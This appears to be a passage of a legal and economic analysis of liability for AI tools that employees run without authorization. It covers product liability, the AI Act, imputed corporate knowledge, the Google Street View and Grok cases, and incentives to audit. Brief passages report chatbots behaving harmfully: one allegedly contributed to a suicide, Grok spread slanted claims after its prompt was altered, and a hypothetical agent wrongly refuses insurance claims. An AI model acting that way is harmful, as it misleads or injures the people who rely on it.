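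The closest precedent is the European Court of Justice's *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001), decided under the old directive. According to the judgment, available on BAILII, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at a Danish hospital in November 1990. Staff flushed the kidney with a defective fluid made by another hospital's laboratory, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. The public authority that owned both hospitals argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation. The Court read the exemptions narrowly and rejected this argument because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient. It made no difference that the patient paid nothing.

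The same approach produces different answers for three versions of the calculator.

In the first, nurses use the calculator on the ward. Similar use on a patient defeated the defense in *Veedfald*, and the new directive's wording makes the point clearer. The hospital's best reply is that the *nurse* put the calculator into service, against the hospital's will. *Veedfald* gives this some support, since the Court accepted that the exemption can cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use of an unfinished product. But the German bill's notes limit the defense to cases where a third party takes the product out of the manufacturing process against the maker's will, which German lawyers call the factory gate principle. A nurse treating the hospital's patients is hardly a third party. The reply should work better if a colleague used an early draft that the nurse had forbidden anyone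 to try.

Suppose a nurse adds a dose calculator to a hospital's website so that patients can adjust their doses at home. This supplies the calculator to the public, so the hospital's defense that it never supplied the product fails unless the court treats the nurse's act as separate from the hospital's.

In the third case, an outsider copies the calculator from an unprotected page and a clinic elsewhere relies on it. If the copied version was unfinished, the hospital has a strong defense that it never put the calculator into service. If nurses had already been using the calculator for months, the hospital had put it into service, and the defense seems to fail on its wording. The hospital would then have to argue that the copy was a different product. Copies of software are identical, unlike bottles of fluid, and the directive has no rule on whether a copy counts as a different product.

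### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original date was December 9, which left products launched that day under neither directive until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. Older tools stay under the old law, but an employer without an inventory may be unable to show when its staff first used one. A later change substantial enough to make an old tool a new product can also bring it under the new rules.

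Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany has since finished. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the new act on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4.

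If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a patient there cannot enforce it directly against a private hospital, because directives bind states. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A public hospital faces more legal risk, because claimants can sometimes rely on a clear provision of an overdue directive against a public body.

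The directive also leaves states few choices. One is whether to keep the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland excludes that defense. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier for claimants to show that proving a defect is excessively difficult, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### Provider or deployer under the AI Act

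The EU's AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no claim for damages. It affects the patient indirectly, because the recitals to the product directive treat a "provider" under the Act as a manufacturer, and a court can presume a defect if the Act's safety rules were broken.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an organization can become a provider by building an internal tool. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. An employee who pastes work into an outside chatbot can make the employer a deployer only, but one who builds an agent and runs it for the employer may also make the employer a provider.

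Whether the employer's "authority" extends to a tool it never approved is uncertain. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices link authority to responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how staff use it. They regard the company as the deployer when employees act within its procedures and under its control. An employee who evades those procedures does not fit this description, and the employer can argue that it never decided to use the system. But companies could easily evade the Act if only the employees were responsible when they used a prohibited system for the company's benefit. The exclusion of personal use also suggests that professional use should have a professional deployer.

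The duties have started at different times:

| Date | Duties | Example of an unauthorized system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices | A team leader's app that infers staff emotions from video calls |
| August 2, 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | An employee's chatbot on the company website |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | The logistics manager's résumé agent |

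The last date was originally August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. After the new date, the résumé agent would be especially burdensome for the logistics company. Anyone who adapts a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to manage its risks, keep technical documentation and have it assessed before use. A manager who built the agent over a weekend will not have met these duties.

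### Great Britain

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for death, personal injury and damage to private property. Parliament passed it to implement the EU's old directive, and the new one does not apply because of Brexit. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". In *St Albans City Council v ICL* (1996), an English appeal judge remarked that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program by itself does not. That remark did not decide the case and concerned other legislation, but if courts applied it to the Act, a calculator that nurses open in a browser would probably not count as a product.

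The Act is also less suited to internal tools. A producer has a defense if it never supplied the product to anyone else, and the Act has no equivalent of the directive's "putting into service". A claimant could cite *Veedfald*, which held that using a product on a patient is enough and which English courts may still consider.

According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, it is unclear how the Act applies to IT systems. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has been reviewing the regime. Any change will need legislation.

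### The American requirement of a commercial seller

American product liability is mostly state law, and many courts follow the American Law Institute's Restatements. The Restatement (Third) of Torts imposes strict liability on those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". This does not cover someone who sells a used lawn mower to a neighbor, because that person is not in the business of selling mowers. It also does not cover a company that runs a program for its own purposes, because the company has not distributed the program.

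Hospitals have a further defense, because most courts treat them as service providers. In *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services* (1995), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to hold a hospital and a surgeon strictly liable for a defective jaw implant, even though the patient had received and paid for it. A claim over a dose calculator used only by ward staff would be even weaker. Strict liability is more likely if the employer gives the tool to customers, since distribution need not involve a sale. A bank that offers its app free to account holders could be distributing a product, and an unapproved feature that an employee added would be part of that product.

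The claimant must also show that software is a product, and courts disagree on whether it is. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man sued over an algorithm that New Jersey judges used in deciding whom to release before trial. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals held that the algorithm was not a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and because it was neither tangible nor similar to something tangible. The court also regarded the algorithm's output as guidance, which strict liability does not cover. A strict liability claim over an employee's internal scoring tool would fail for the same reasons.

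A federal judge in Florida reached the opposite result in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the application's design and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Both rulings may be right, because the chatbot, which Character.AI offered to the public, resembles an ordinary consumer product much more closely than the New Jersey algorithm, which judges used for advice.

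The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products. Petrin still described it as a proposal in May 2026.

The table predicts the hospital's strict liability for the calculator in each system and leaves aside negligence and contract.

| How the injury happened | EU, new directive | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses used it on patients | Probably liable | Doubtful, since software may not be a product and the hospital may not have supplied it | Probably not liable |
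| Patients used it on the hospital's website | Probably liable | Doubtful, since software may not be a product | Unclear |
| An outsider copied an unfinished version | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |

### AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

A separate form of strict liability, which comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), applies to activities instead of products. In that case, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbor's mine. The owner had taken care and had not known about the shafts, but he was liable because he had collected something dangerous on his land for his own purposes.

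American courts developed a rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply the rule to training and deploying advanced AI systems whose dangerous capabilities their developers cannot reliably predict or control.

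The argument for strict liability relies on a weakness in negligence law. Courts can judge how carefully a company ran an AI system, but they rarely ask whether the company should have run it at all. Suppose an agent that controls valves at a chemical plant saves $20,000 a year. Even with every reasonable precaution, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for accidents, so it keeps the agent. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $50,000 a year to save $20,000, so it switches the agent off.

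There are good objections to applying strict liability for dangerous activities to AI in general. Surveys of employees show that AI is already in common use. Most of what employees do with it creates no significant risk of physical harm. Checking and access limits also prevent many accidents, and courts are reluctant to impose strict liability where care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because a careful inspection could have prevented the leak. Weil's case is strongest for the developers of the most capable systems, where it is much less clear that care is enough to prevent harm. Petrin reports that strict liability designed for AI remains theoretical.

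English law is an even less promising source. Courts have confined *Rylands* to exceptional uses of land from which something dangerous escapes, and they do not allow claims under it for personal injury. Some civil codes are more flexible. Article 2050 of Italy's civil code makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity liable unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to prevent the harm. Until 2018, Italy's data protection code applied this rule to the processing of personal data, so the rule has covered office work with computers.

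An employer that knew nothing of its employee's agent can also object that it did not carry on the activity. *Rylands* only partly answers this objection. The mill owner was liable even though he did not know of the danger, but he knew that he was building a reservoir, while the employer did not know that it had an agent. The employer's position is closer to that of Wells Fargo in *Parrott v. Wells, Fargo & Co.* (1872), which had accepted an ordinary-looking crate without knowing that it contained nitroglycerine. The crate was leaking when it reached San Francisco, and it exploded when an employee tried to open it. The US Supreme Court held that the company was not liable to the owner of the damaged building because it had no reason to suspect the contents. However, the claim was for negligence, and the crate belonged to someone else, whereas an unauthorized agent is usually doing the employer's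 work.

The claimant can also avoid the question of knowledge through vicarious liability. If running the agent were abnormally dangerous, the employee who ran it would be strictly liable and the employer would be vicariously liable, even if neither had been careless. The claimant could then recover from the employer when a careful employee's system causes harm, which vicarious liability would not otherwise allow.

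At a place like the chemical plant, the claimant may not need to argue about AI, because storing large amounts of toxic gas can itself be abnormally dangerous and the company knows that it stores the gas. American law generally holds the company strictly liable even if another person's unexpected carelessness causes the release. If a technician's secret agent opens the wrong valve, the neighbors can sue over the gas, and proving that it had never heard of the agent would not help the company.

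## What an organization is taken to know

An organization can owe damages or a fine for an unauthorized AI system that none of its managers had heard of. What it knew still affects how much it owes, how long people have to sue it, when it must report an incident, and whether its directors could be personally liable. An organization has no mind of its own, so courts need rules on whose knowledge counts as the organization's.

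### Where knowledge changes the outcome

American courts can award punitive damages to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the claimant. In California, an employer is liable for them over an employee's wrong only if it knew in advance that the employee was unfit and consciously disregarded the danger, authorized or ratified the wrong, or was itself guilty of malice, fraud or oppression. In a company, that knowledge or approval must come from an officer, a director or a "managing agent". The California Supreme Court held in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) that managing agents are employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. The claims handler in the insurance example is not a managing agent, and the line manager probably isn't either.

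Some wrongs require a particular state of mind. In Wisconsin, for instance, an insurer acts in bad faith if it had no reasonable basis for refusing a claim and either knew this or recklessly disregarded it. A policyholder who proves bad faith can recover more than the policy promised. If nobody at the insurer read the agent's refusal letters, nobody there knew they were baseless, so the policyholder would have to argue that sending them unread was reckless.

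Under England's Limitation Act 1980, if a defendant deliberately conceals a fact relevant to a legal claim, the time limit for suing does not start until the claimant discovers the concealment or could have done so with reasonable diligence. The same rule applies when the defendant's agent conceals the fact. If a handler falsely tells a customer that an experienced assessor reviewed their insurance claim, the customer may therefore have longer to sue the insurer.

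Reporting deadlines also depend on knowledge. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline runs from when the controller becomes aware of a breach, which Europe's data protection authorities take to mean reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The US health privacy rules are more specific about whose knowledge counts. A hospital must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and the discovery date is the first day that any member of its workforce, other than the person who committed the breach, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a nurse pastes patients' charts into a chatbot, the nurse's own knowledge does not count as discovery, but the knowledge of a colleague who notices does.

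### Imputation, and the employee who acts against the employer

Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal such as an employer has notice of any fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The rule applies to the principal's dealings with third parties. In a Florida case that the American Law Institute cites as an application of the rule, homeowners were bound by terms printed on packages of roof shingles because their roofers had opened the packages.

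Imputation does not require the employee to have told anyone. If it did, an organization would benefit when staff kept bad news to themselves. The handler's job was to decide claims, so the fact that software was deciding them is material to that job, and the insurer probably cannot deny knowing it in a dispute with a policyholder.

Section 5.04 makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal's interests, intending to serve only the agent's own purposes or someone else's. The word "only" keeps the exception narrow. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as covering conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal. Breaking an AI policy to clear a backlog does not qualify, because the insurer wanted the backlog cleared. The exception does cover a handler who refuses valid claims out of revenge.

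Even then, the employer may be taken to know what the employee knew. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Adverse Interest Exception* allows jurors to hold the principal liable if the claimant dealt with the agent in good faith and the agent acted within his or her authority, or if the principal ratified the conduct or knowingly benefited from it. A policyholder who received a malicious refusal could rely on good faith, but the neighbor whose medical details appeared on the public page could not, because the neighbor never dealt with the insurer. An insurer that discovers the malicious refusals and keeps the money it saved would lose the exception's protection.

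Imputation helps less when a claimant alleges that the insurer supervised the handler badly. If the handler's own knowledge counted as a warning to the insurer, every employer would have been warned of every wrong its employees committed. The claimant needs to show that someone else knew or should have known.

### Constructive knowledge

Constructive knowledge is what an organization would have learned by making reasonable inquiries. In *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1911), a passenger slipped on a banana peel on a station platform, and nobody could show that an employee had seen it. The peel was black, dry, gritty and trodden flat. The Massachusetts court held that a jury could infer that it had lain there long enough for the staff to find and remove it. The insurer's logs are similar evidence. They recorded one login opening hundreds of files a night for weeks, so the agent could have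 been found, and the insurer had weeks to find it.

This kind of knowledge is enough for negligence and for the American health privacy deadline, but not where a statute or tort requires actual knowledge or intent. What it covers also depends on whether the organization had a duty to investigate. In American law, people have "reason to know" a fact if they could infer it from information they already have, while learning what they "should know" may require investigation. Section 5.03 imputes only what the agent knows or has reason to know. If a security analyst sees an alert about the handler's login, the insurer has notice of what the analyst could infer from it, but not necessarily of what a week's investigation would have uncovered.

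### Collective knowledge

Several employees may each know part of the truth while none knows all of it. The leading American ruling on combining their knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single cash payment. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in May 1985.

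The offense required a willful violation. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their employment. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. The appeals court upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise escape conviction by keeping their departments apart.

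Under the judge's instructions, the jury could not find willfulness just by combining what different employees innocently knew. It had to conclude either that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. There was evidence of both. A teller testified that a head teller knew a withdrawal was reportable but chose not to report it because McDonough was a good customer. Staff had also suspected that he was a bookmaker, and under the bank's own manual, multiple transactions counted as one.

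Other courts have been warier of the doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government combine what different employees innocently knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Petrin notes that in Canada and the United Kingdom, direct corporate liability traditionally requires a wrong by someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind", so a claimant there would struggle to establish liability by combining the knowledge of junior staff.

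The jury could also treat the bank's conduct after the last withdrawal as evidence of its earlier attitude. The bank learned in August 1984 that law enforcement was investigating McDonough, yet filed no reports for another nine months. Although a claimant cannot use later improvements to prove negligence, *Bank of New England* shows that prosecutors can use a failure to improve as evidence of willfulness.

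### Willful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had avoided learning whether a product it copied was patented. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its French competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer was made for sale outside the United States, so it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent.

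In the judgment, which the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, has published, the Court set out two requirements for treating willful blindness as knowledge:

1. The defendant must actually believe that the fact is very probably true.
2. The defendant must also do something on purpose to keep from finding out.

The lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court held that this test was too lenient because it required neither a belief that the fact was highly probable nor any active effort to stay ignorant. It still upheld the verdict because withholding the truth from the lawyer could satisfy the stricter test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Court had applied the doctrine in a civil patent case, and the Court's wording could extend to all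 federal crimes that require knowledge.

If an insurer's head of security believes that claims staff have probably connected AI agents to customer records and cancels a planned scan so that no one can prove it, both requirements are met. If the head of security believes the same thing but never gets around to ordering a scan, only the first is met, although the inaction may be reckless. If the possibility never occurred to anyone, the insurer is at most negligent. The doctrine covers deliberate avoidance but not inaction, which is one reason an organization can benefit from avoiding knowledge.

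### What the insurer knew

The table applies the four rules to three versions of the insurance example. In the third, the monitoring system raised an alert about the handler's login, and an analyst closed it without asking questions.

| Rule | Only the handler knows | The line manager also knows | The security team ignored an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | The insurer knows that an agent is refusing claims, but this is not a warning about the handler | The insurer knows, and has had a warning | The insurer knows that a login is behaving strangely |
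| Constructive knowledge | Likely, because of the logs | Likely, and includes errors that a sample of letters would have shown | Very likely |
| Collective knowledge | Adds nothing | Adds little | Can join the alert to what the handler knows |
| Willful blindness | No | Only if the manager suspected errors and avoided checking | Only if the analyst suspected the truth and avoided it |

Knowing that a system exists is different from knowing that it is faulty. The handler did not realize that the agent was misreading the water damage exclusion, and may not have realized that the web page was public. Even if a court imputes everything the handler knew to the insurer, the insurer is taken to have known only that software was refusing claims and that no one was reading the letters. That is strong evidence of carelessness and some evidence of recklessness, but it does not prove that the insurer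 meant to refuse valid claims.

The line manager's knowledge is the most damaging to the insurer because the manager had authority to stop the agent and told the handler to carry on. The ignored alert is more ambiguous. Security teams receive many false alarms, and an overworked analyst who closes an alert has not tried to stay ignorant. But if the same login triggers an alert every night for a month, a claimant can reasonably compare the insurer's response with the indifference in *Bank of New England*.

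### Google Street View

Google Street View is the best-documented public case of a company disputing what it knew about its employee's software. From 2007, Google's Street View cars photographed streets and mapped Wi-Fi networks. An engineer working on Street View as a side project had written code in 2006 that also recorded "payload data", the content people were sending over unencrypted networks, including emails, passwords and search histories.

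The engineer disclosed the collection of payload data to others at Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, in October 2006 he gave the whole Street View team a document noting that Google would log such data. He also told two colleagues about it, one of them a senior manager. He had considered privacy but dismissed the concern because the cars would not stay near anyone for long. He listed a discussion with a Google lawyer as a task, but nobody made sure that it happened.

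The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, found that one engineer had checked the code line by line for errors and five had installed it in the cars, as quoted in Consumerist's *FCC Report Says Google Knew It Was Collecting Data* (2012). Yet everyone on the project told the FCC they had not known about the data collection. Managers said they had not read the document, and one said he had approved it before it was written. The engineer who checked the code said reviewing the document was not part of his duties, according to NDTV's *Denials over Google Street View*.

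The matter became public in 2010, after German regulators began asking questions. Google first denied collecting payload data, then said it had only fragments, and later admitted it had complete emails. In a blog post that October, Google (2010) said it had "mistakenly collected" the data, and it appointed a director of privacy. It maintained that it had never authorized the collection.

On these facts, a claimant would have a strong case for imputation. The engineer wrote the code as part of his work on the project, and he was not acting against his employer, since he hoped the data would be useful in other Google products. What the senior manager had heard would be a separate basis for imputation. Willful blindness is harder to show. Approving a document before it is written is careless, but nothing in the published findings shows that the managers suspected what it would contain. The Laboratorium's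 *Google's Wardriving* (2012), a legal commentary, blamed the managers more than the engineer, who had thought about the law and written down his concerns.

The authorities decided much less than this record might have allowed. The Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry in October 2010, and the Justice Department followed in May 2011. In April 2012 the FCC took no action over the collection itself. According to Consumer Watchdog's *FCC Reveals New Twist In Google ‘Street View’ Case*, the FCC said there was no clear precedent for applying the Communications Act to Wi-Fi, and that important facts were unresolved because the engineer had exercised his constitutional right not to testify. The FCC fined Google $25,000 for failing to respond properly to its inquiry, and Google paid while disputing many of the facts. *FCC Investigation of Google Street View*, by EPIC, a privacy group that had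 asked for the investigation, criticizes the FCC for relying on Google's statements instead of examining the data captured in the United States.

Google later paid $7 million to settle with 38 states and the District of Columbia, and agreed to train its employees and create a company-wide privacy program. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Google*, Google told the states that executives had been unaware of the collection. A class action on behalf of about 60 million people settled for $13 million, or about 22 cents each, and an appeal court approved the settlement in December 2021. JURIST's *US federal appeals court rejects appeal over Google Street View class settlement* (2021) reports that the money was to go to other recipients because paying everyone was not feasible. The class had sued under the federal Wiretap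 Act, which punishes *intentional* interception. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether the engineer's intention was also Google's.

In Germany, Hamburg's prosecutors dropped a criminal investigation in November 2012, and the city's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, took up the case. In April 2013 he fined Google €145,000 for negligently recording personal data without authorization, according to the official announcement reproduced in Engadget's *Google fined $190,000 in Germany for illegal WiFi snooping* (2013). The engineer had written the code on purpose, but Caspar called the company's breach negligent and said its internal controls had "failed seriously". German law then capped fines at €150,000 for negligence and €300,000 for intent, so treating the engineer's intention as Google's would have doubled the maximum fine.

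Caspar called these limits totally inadequate and pointed to the draft GDPR, which proposed fines of up to 2% of turnover. For Google, whose 2012 revenue was about $50 billion, the maximum would have been about $1 billion. Under the GDPR as enacted, the authority could also have fined Google without showing that management knew.

### xAI and the changes to Grok

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed the behavior of its chatbot Grok on unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company attributed that change to a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses*.

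On May 14, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users on X. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, violating its policies, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* reports. An employee made the change, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

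Google had said that its managers did not know what a piece of software did. xAI, however, had built and approved Grok, and only the change to it was unauthorized. xAI explained the incidents in public statements, not in a lawsuit, and those explanations would be a weak defense to a claim about the second incident, because the company had known since February that one employee could alter what Grok told the public. Anyone harmed in May could argue that xAI should already have introduced the controls it announced afterwards.

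### Directors and officers

The rules on imputation treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but not as each director's. Directors are personally liable for poor oversight only if they themselves acted in bad faith. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company instead of the people it harmed.

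The basic duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which arose after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about compliance. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously fail to monitor them. Such a conscious failure includes ignoring "red flags", or warnings that something is seriously wrong.

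Most oversight claims against directors fail, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The company made little besides ice cream, yet its board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court allowed the claim because the directors had made no effort to oversee a risk that was "mission critical". In *In re McDonald's* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, normally limited to their own area. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An insurer's chief information security officer could therefore face a claim for ignoring alerts about customer records, even if the alerts never reached the board.

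Deciding claims correctly and protecting customers' records are plainly central to an insurer's business. A board that never receives reports on either is in a similar position to Blue Bell's. Directors who receive regular reports on cybersecurity have probably done enough to avoid personal liability, even if none of the reports mentions AI agents. The closest precedent is the SolarWinds case, in which hackers had inserted malicious code into the company's software and the board had apparently not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because the directors had delegated the subject to committees, and their poor oversight did not amount to bad faith.

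Petrin wrote in May 2026 that how these duties apply to AI was still untested, but expects claims to become easier where AI is central to a company's business or carries high risk. Directors can learn which harms to expect from lawsuits by injured people. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the two companies' directors would do with that finding. By the same reasoning, a bank's directors would find it harder to say they had never thought about staff uploading customer data now that Community Bank has publicly reported such an incident. Petrin also expects shareholders to have difficulty showing that directors consciously ignored a danger if people could not foresee what the AI would do.

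The most direct judicial comment on unauthorized AI comes from *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), an Australian case about the former leadership of the casino company Star Entertainment. The Federal Court discussed directors who use AI to summarize their board papers, and according to Petrin it said that boards should adopt formal policies "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". The remark was about directors' own use of AI, not an oversight claim about staff, but it suggests that a court may count it against directors if they know about unapproved use and let it continue.

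No court appears to have decided an oversight claim over employees' unauthorized AI. Shareholders have sued companies for exaggerating what their AI products could do, but those cases concern statements to investors and do not address what a board must do to find AI systems its staff have built.

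## How each rule changes the decision to look

An organization that looks for unauthorized AI systems pays for the search. If it finds one, it may also have to compensate people who would otherwise never have learned who harmed them. It can avoid both costs by not looking, unless someone else finds the system. Economists developed the main models of this choice for other kinds of corporate wrongdoing, but the models apply fairly well to unauthorized AI systems.

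### Taking care and doing less

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) makes the general argument behind the chemical plant example, in which a careful company kept running a dangerous agent under negligence but switched it off under strict liability. In Shavell's taxi example, fares under negligence leave out the cost of injuries that careful drivers still cause to pedestrians, so passengers take too many rides. Strict liability adds that cost to the fare. Similarly, an insurer that is liable only for negligence and has a sound AI policy can ignore the remaining harm when it decides how much claims work its staff may automate.

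The neighbor is a stranger to the insurer, as pedestrians are to the taxi company, but policyholders are customers, and Shavell shows that customers can sometimes protect themselves. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones, and the law need not intervene. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, because diners can't tell it from the others. Policyholders are in that position because nobody outside an insurer can see whether its staff run hidden agents, so the insurer won't earn more from policyholders by looking for those agents.

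Strict liability works in Shavell's analysis because the driver pays for every accident. A pedestrian usually knows that a car hit them, but a refused policyholder may not know that software wrote the letter, and the neighbor may never learn that a stranger read the accident file. If a firm pays for only one harm in ten, it treats $600,000 of harm as $60,000. The standard correction is to divide the harm by the probability of having to pay, so this firm would owe ten times the harm when someone catches it.

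### Why the employer pays, and why instructions fail

In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), Sykes asked when it makes sense for the employer to be liable as well as the employee. One reason for employer liability is that few employees could pay the damages. Employers are also usually better at bearing risk. A company with many employees can predict its yearly losses fairly well, its shareholders own shares in other companies, and one insurance policy for the whole staff costs less to run than hundreds of individual ones.

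Moving the loss from employees to the employer may make employees less careful. If the employer cannot observe how they work, telling them to be careful or banning unapproved AI is not enough. An employee can ignore the instruction, cause no loss most of the time, and claim to have complied when something goes wrong.

Sykes's alternative is to link pay to results, by rewarding employees who avoid losses or penalizing those who cause them. But risk-averse employees demand higher wages if their pay becomes uncertain, and large penalties don't work on people with few savings. German and French law also limits what an employer can recover from its staff. The employer can instead make the conduct observable, which for hidden software means looking for it.

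### When liability discourages looking

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Arlen argued that strict liability can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman restated the argument and compared possible remedies in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make the authorities more likely to catch it. Limiting how many files a login can open is mainly preventive, while scanning laptops for AI agents is policing.

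Strict liability encourages prevention because every wrong the firm prevents reduces what it expects to pay. Policing deters some employees, which reduces the firm's liability, but it also exposes wrongs that would have stayed hidden, which increases that liability.

In one of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect one offense in five. If the firm monitors, only three employees offend, but the authorities detect half of the offenses. With a fine of F for each detected offense, the firm's expected fines are

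- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F

Monitoring prevents two offenses and raises the firm's expected fines by half, before counting its own cost. A larger fine only widens the gap.

In a second example, monitoring works better. Only two employees offend, and the authorities detect one offense in three, so expected fines fall from F to two-thirds of F. A large enough fine will now lead the firm to monitor, but the standard formula sets it too low. The formula divides the harm from each offense, h, by the chance of detection, which gives a fine of 3h. Monitoring then saves the firm h in fines but prevents 3h of harm to the public. The fine would have to be 9h for the firm's savings to equal the harm prevented. The firm would then expect to pay three times the harm of each remaining offense, so it would overspend on prevention and cut back useful work.

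Strict liability also makes it hard for a firm to convince its staff that it is looking. Once employees believe an announcement about scans, they are already deterred, so actually scanning would only add costs and reveal wrongs. Employees can work this out and may ignore the announcement. Arlen and Kraakman propose making the firm pay more if it did not police properly, which would give it a reason to carry out the scans.

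Their analysis mainly concerns intentional wrongs, but most harm from unauthorized AI is accidental. They say it also applies, with some changes, to accidents governed by strict liability. The argument about policing fits hidden AI well, because the employee conceals the tool on purpose even if the harm is accidental.

### The cost of an audit

Suppose an employee's hidden system has already caused $500,000 of harm and will cause an expected $100,000 more if it keeps running. An audit costs $20,000 and has an 80% chance of finding the system. If it does, the firm shuts the system down and pays for the past harm. If the firm does not audit, or the audit misses the system, there is a 10% chance that the system is discovered some other way, in which case the firm pays for all $600,000.

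The audit is clearly worthwhile for the public. It prevents an expected $80,000 of harm (80% of $100,000) for $20,000. With full liability for whatever comes to light, the firm's expected costs are

- not looking: 0.1 × $600,000 = $60,000
- looking: $20,000 + 0.8 × $500,000 + 0.2 × 0.1 × $600,000 = $432,000

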